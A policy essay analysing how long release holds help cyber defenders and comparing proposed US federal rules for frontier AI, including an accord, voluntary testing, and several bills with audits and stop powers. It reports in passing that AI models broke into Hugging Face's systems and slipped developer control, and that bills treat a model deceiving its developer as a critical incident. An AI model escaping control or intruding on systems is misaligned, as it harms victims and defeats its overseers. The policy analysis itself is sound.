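A hold can help defenders only until attackers get the same ability from someone else. If officials hold a model for *d* days and an equally capable open model appears *L* days after the American one would have come out, the head start is

min(*d*, *L*)

If the matching foreign open model lags the American one by 120 days, all 30 days of a hold are useful. If the lag is only ten days, the hold helps defenders for ten days, and for the next 20 it only deprives American customers of a model that foreigners can match. This assumes that attackers could misuse the American model as soon as it came out. If its safeguards worked perfectly, attackers would have to wait for the open model anyway, so the hold would add little protection.

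How much a head start helps depends on how fast people repair their systems. In the invented example below, a new model reveals a set of flaws. A software company's staff fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, while a hospital's staff take 180 days to do the same.

| Defenders' head start | Flaws still open at the software company | Flaws still open at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
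| 30 days | 50% | 89% |
| 120 days | 6% | 63% |
| 210 days | 1% | 45% |

The last two rows correspond to AISI's range of four to seven months. A 30-day hold helps the software company a great deal but does little for the hospital, where most flaws would still be open after four months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. In the example, shortening the lag from seven months to four would raise the share of the hospital's flaws that are still open from 45% to 63%.

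Repairs can also help attackers. Software makers often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A head start is therefore most useful to companies that can install updates quickly, and an agency that arranged early access should also help defenders deliver the repairs.

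Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that the delay mattered much. In an autumn post, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and more than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence of serious harm. A wave of reports of critical software flaws followed, which some programmers called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects a period of expensive repairs and turbulence.

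His evidence can't show what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, the Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for months to find and fix flaws. Disaster may have been avoided because the danger was exaggerated or because the head start worked. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, and others may take longer to prepare.

Open models help defenders too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Each claim is plausible for a different kind of defender. Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack, as they did in July, but few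 hospitals have such engineers.

The futility argument is correct about any model no better than the best open one. Holding back Amazon's Ergo in December would have achieved little, because people could already download the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. A sensible threshold for review would therefore rise with the best open model, so that review covers only dangerous abilities that no downloadable model yet has. Officials would have to measure each ability separately, since a model may be ordinary at writing and well ahead at hacking.

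Biology is harder, because a lag of a few months is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. If a foreign developer published a model that could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, an American release rule could not prevent the release or recall the copies. The government would need agreements with other countries, and protections that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

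## How small a federal role could deal with the failures of the market?

Federal law could change what the leading American developers do, even though no American rule can recall a Chinese model. A useful law would give officials or the public information that companies now keep to themselves, or make companies weigh harm to other people more heavily. It would cause little delay and leave little room for favouritism. It would also cover models that companies use only internally, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI never meant to release.

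By early December 2026, the options ranged from a voluntary accord to a full licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Senators have also discussed a fourth bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its terms in September, before any text was public.

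| Option | What it requires | Who judges | Timing | Can it block a release? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | Nothing by law; signatories promise controls and audits | An outside auditor and the company's board | First steps due by January 31, 2027 | No | No order to appeal |
| Voluntary CAISI testing | Nothing | CAISI reports, the company decides | Some weeks before release | No | The company can decline |
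| OpenAI's proposal | An evaluation | The evaluator reports, the company decides | As long as the evaluation takes | No | No order to appeal |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Private evaluators, then the government | Yearly audits in the July text | Yes, in the revised version | Federal court |
| Senate draft | Products designed to prevent catastrophes | Undecided in September | Undecided in September | Yes, for certain models | Federal court |
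| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards and testing | Government evaluators, then the commerce secretary | Most duties start after 18 months | Yes | Federal court |
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Private evaluators, then the regulator | The model waits for an answer | Yes, every model until approval | Federal court |

The Senate negotiators mentioned a right to go to court. For the other three bills, the last column gives the ordinary rule, which lets a company ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision. Congress can make exceptions to that rule, as it did for export controls.

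### A promise with deadlines

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, and make sure they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

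Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Its supporters disagree about what should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

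The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31.

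The accord covers internal models, an advantage over a rule about releases, and it adds almost no delay. But it mainly gives a company's directors information that its engineers already have. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or show them to CAISI.

Better-informed directors may still act more carefully. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. A director who ignored an auditor's written warning about a model might face a similar suit. But shareholders sue over their own losses, which can be far smaller than the harm to everyone else, so the threat of a suit has the same limit as the company's own fear of ruin.

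Two weeks before the accord, the advocates who wrote to Senate leaders through ARI objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The objection also applies to the accord, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord's defenders can reply that six competing companies agreed in one day to audits that Congress has not managed to require. That reply will be more persuasive if an audit finding leads a company to change its plans.

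Even a voluntary accord gives officials some informal influence. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that set the deadlines, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon before the government blacklisted the company. A signatory might reasonably hesitate to tell him it needed more time.

### Tests that leave the decision with the company

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier suggest that developers voluntarily let CAISI test a model some weeks before its release. If the tests ran alongside the company's own preparations, they would add little or no delay. But a company with a worrying model can refuse, or can hand it over too late for CAISI to find much.

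Competition makes developers more tempted to refuse voluntary testing. In the earlier game between two rival developers, each did better by skipping a month of tests, and a voluntary scheme wouldn't change that. If the law required both to spend the month testing, neither could take the other's customers by skipping it, and each would earn $5 billion instead of $3 billion.

This is the best argument for OpenAI's proposal to make the test compulsory even if officials can't act on a bad result. A rule without a minimum testing period would do much less, since a company could give testers access for an afternoon and then release the model. Senator Mark Warner's bill sets the minimum at 45 days, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it. If testing started only when the model was otherwise ready, 45 days would take up about a quarter of the model's six months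 at the frontier. The delay would be much shorter if testers got access while the company was still working on its safeguards.

Government testing, even without the power to block a release, can also change what a company expects to pay after a disaster. Suppose official results raised a developer's chance of being held liable from 25% to 50%, because it could no longer say that nobody had warned it. If damages were high enough, the threat of lawsuits could then fully deter a company worth $1 trillion from causing harms of up to $500 billion, instead of $250 billion. This works only if victims can get the results. Most of the effect disappears if officials classify them or if Congress shields cooperating companies from lawsuits.

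Critics of OpenAI's proposal can object that a developer close to bankruptcy, the company that most needs stopping, may release a model that failed every test because it has little left to lose. Opponents of any compulsory test worry instead that officials will act on a bad result anyway, through export controls or government contracts. But officials did not need a compulsory test to impose the June controls on Fable 5, so denying them better evidence is a poor protection against bad decisions.

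### The FRONTIER Act and the draft behind it

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated for months. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, examined the draft before the FRONTIER Act came out. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, moved it out of NIST and put it in charge of a system of private auditors. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought courts would apply that phrase to more than the three state frontier laws and opposed passing the draft as written.

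Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's duties depend on a developer's size. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Such a developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it had done so. For a "very large" developer, which has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, a licensed private evaluator would also judge whether its precautions were good enough.

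Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the size and the probability of each. This is almost the same as the formula for a release that benefits society. The earlier hypothetical release, with a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of harm, has an expected harm of $20 billion, so it fails if its total benefit is $15 billion. If the company spends $2 billion on safeguards that halve the risk, the expected harm falls to $10 billion and the model passes. The company would not have bought those safeguards to protect its own money, so an evaluator who insisted on them would correct a market failure.

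But the definition can also let a company neglect a worthwhile precaution. If the total benefit were $35 billion, the model would pass with no new safeguards, even though spending $2 billion on them would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. Congress could fix this by telling evaluators to ask whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

The bill is stronger on incidents. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds the bill counts as critical need not involve any harm. They are theft of a model's weights or other unauthorised access to them, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows much greater danger. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, even though nobody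 was hurt.

The safety plan must also cover decisions to use a model internally. But a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on models for its own use and sold nothing would not need a plan or an audit. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its work. However, if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

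Officials would have less discretion than they have now. The Commerce Department would have to propose its rules in public and consider comments, whereas the White House's current framework is secret. Audits would also cause little delay, since companies would need one each year rather than one for each release. Opponents can fairly object that evaluators' private methods would become the real standard, and that only a company with a large legal department could argue with the evaluators. The size thresholds address much of this concern by exempting nearly every start-up.

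Supporters of tougher rules have a better objection. Bullock pointed out that under the earlier draft, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's advice. Trahan's revised version gives the government power to block a dangerous model but still sets no binding federal safety standards. A company could therefore know that the government might block its model without knowing how safe the model had to be.

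### Who should do the inspecting?

Private evaluators appeal to people who distrust federal agencies, because several can compete and none can ban a product. But the developer being evaluated usually pays them. Bullock expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete over who gives developers the least trouble, in which case developers would hire careful auditors only if they feared lawsuits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who audits the auditors. That is a good question, even though Desai's firm sells such assessments and she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

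Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from each of five developers. If it fails one developer's model, it may lose that developer's $10 million a year. If it passes a dangerous model and the government finds out, it may lose its licence and all $50 million. The threat to its licence outweighs the threat of losing the client only if the chance of being found out is above 20%. Without licensing, only possible lawsuits and damage to its reputation would deter it from passing a dangerous model.

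Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator loses its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The bill also bars financial ties between auditors and developers, beyond payment for the work, and requires Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the industry remains independent. These precautions are sensible, but somebody in government has to check the evaluators' work often enough to make the threat of losing a licence believable.

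Evaluators can also work inside a company all year. In September Senator Adam Schiff called this one of the most promising suggestions for AI safety and argued that the law should require it of every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Two companies have since begun without a law requiring it. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

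Resident evaluators could catch problems that a pre-release test misses, because they can see what goes wrong during training and internal use. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in, and outsiders with daily access to the records might have found it sooner. Resident evaluators would do less to inform the public, since a company can redact their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, and can presumably end a voluntary arrangement.

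The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. They could draw on classified intelligence, and developers could not remove them. But Anthropic has good reason, after its dispute with the Pentagon, not to want officials reading its internal messages. Being on site also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will act. American bank supervisors had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and several of those banks still needed a rescue.

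The government could reasonably leave most testing to licensed private evaluators. Officials would tell them which threats matter, check a sample of their work, and receive their reports without the developer's redactions. This would need fewer federal staff than direct inspection, but the government would still have to decide who is qualified and what to do about a bad result.

### Two ways to stop a model

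The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. According to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise civil penalties and due process, and say the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face might more easily recover the cost of the July attack. Such recovery would correct an externality directly, up to the amount the developer could pay.

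Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills because it could also limit the pace of development. CAISI could require a developer to keep the growth of its models' abilities within set limits and to keep people meaningfully involved in the work, which in effect would let CAISI ban AI research that runs without people. This addresses the race between developers more directly than any release rule, since it could bind all of them at once. It also gives officials far more discretion. To limit the pace, they would have to measure abilities with tests that can become obsolete within months, and a mistake would hold back every useful product of the research.

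The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would be a milder way to watch internal models. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without people. The results could help officials judge when a speed limit might be worth considering, but the bill would not let them impose one.

The SAFE AI Act would let officials issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then, officials would have few of the tests and standards that should guide those orders. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold over those 18 months, from the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time human work. The trend may not last that long, but rules written for today's models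 would probably be out of date by the time they took effect.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would instead keep every advanced model off the market until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. A public licensing law would improve on that approach in one respect, because a company could challenge a refusal in court.

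Requiring approval before release also gives a company a strong reason to hand over evidence quickly, because it can't sell the model until officials are satisfied. That closes the information gap more reliably than voluntary requests. But it has the drawbacks of any licensing system, including delays for harmless models and a possible First Amendment challenge, and developers may have to wait if few private evaluators qualify for the work. It also wouldn't cover internal tests, such as OpenAI's in July.

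The Senate talks aimed for something in between. John Thune, the majority leader, was working with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a requirement that developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so developers would have gained something in return. A narrower House proposal would apply only in certain emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

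Any of these powers could be useful against a company that ignores a clear warning. But officials can call almost anything an emergency, so the best protection against misuse is a rule that an order expires within weeks unless a judge extends it.

### Building the capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose building expertise and legal powers now and leaving most detailed rules for later, to try to avoid choosing between these options too early. Bullock argues in his article on the Great American AI Act that this is urgent because AI might raise extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country may need serious regulation, which only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to carry out.

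The plan would require companies to share information with the government, but in the meantime it would delay releases very little compared with licensing. The $100 million a year in the Obernolte and Trahan draft would pay for a serious start. That is the same amount that delaying one model by a single day cost society in the earlier invented example.

The value of this preparation depends on how likely a crisis is. In another invented example, an experienced agency would prevent $100 billion more harm in a crisis than an improvised response would. Funding the agency at $100 million a year for five years would cost $0.5 billion, so it would be worth having if the chance of a crisis in that time were above 0.5%. If the agency also ordered one needless 30-day delay each year, at a cost of $3 billion each, the total cost would rise to $15.5 billion, and the chance of a crisis would have to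 be above 15.5% to justify it.

Salaries are therefore a weak reason to oppose the proposal. The serious objection is that a capable agency will find reasons to intervene, and in the example, even one unnecessary delay a year would matter far more than the agency's budget. Winter and Bullock can answer that officials already intervene without the expertise, as they did with Fable 5.

Critics who want binding standards make the opposite complaint, that by the time a danger is clear enough to justify regulation, it may be too late to write the rules, especially if agencies need six months or a year. Bullock also admits that an agency is only as useful as the people who run it, and in July he thought it far from clear that the Commerce Department would make frontier AI safety a priority. He would build the legal framework anyway, so that officials could use it if later events changed their minds.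 That seems right, but only if the emergency powers expire quickly, because a later administration would inherit them too.

### The smallest combination that works

None of the weakest options is enough on its own. The accord covers internal models but gives the public almost no information, and voluntary testing does not cover companies that refuse it. A modest law could combine the useful parts of several options. It would require the leading developers to report serious incidents within days, including those in their own laboratories. It would also require them to give testers access to models with materially new dangerous abilities, before wide internal use where possible and for a fixed minimum period before release.

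These two duties would close most of the information gap that a government can close. The common testing period would also reduce the competitive pressure to skip tests, and if the law still allowed negligence suits, the test results would make it harder for a careless company to avoid paying damages. Officials would need enough specialists to finish on time. If they missed the deadline, the company could release the model.

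The harder choice is whether to let the government stop a model. That power would matter only when a company saw a bad result and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's pause in August suggests that this may be rare among the most valuable developers, but a poorer one could be more reckless. Without such a power, a commerce secretary who was truly alarmed would use export controls again, without having to publish criteria or persuade a judge. A power to issue short stop orders, which would need a judge's approval to continue, would be smaller than the one Howard Lutnick used in June, as long as Congress also barred officials from using export law to stop models.

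Such an exchange can go wrong in two ways. A bill that took away the government's improvised powers without supplying a workable replacement would suit the developers better than the public. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. If a bill instead added a new power but kept the export route open, officials would have two ways to punish a company they disliked.

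People who want stronger rules can still fairly object that this combination sets no federal safety standard. Developers could take large risks with internal models as long as they reported accidents promptly, and an incident report would be little use after a catastrophe. A small federal role can show officials where the danger is and give them a brief chance to act, but it can't make the companies slow down together. If the main risk comes from the speed of research, only something like the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would address it, and nobody has yet shown how to set such limits well.

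### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will take control of Congress in January after the November elections, which makes hearings and stronger bills more likely but doesn't guarantee a law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3 lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have to reintroduce them. In the present House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

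President Trump, who said at the September signing that AI companies should police themselves, can also veto a bill. Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which would take many Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The FRONTIER Act was bipartisan in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Trahan says they are still talking.

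State AI laws may be the main obstacle to a deal. Obernolte has long wanted federal law to override them, and the July bill was meant to set a uniform national standard. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the two rival bills. Bullock thinks it would be reasonable for federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports to replace only the matching state laws. That might attract enough Republicans to get a bill signed, but Democrats would have to accept that California, New York and Illinois could no longer set stricter rules than the federal ones on those subjects.
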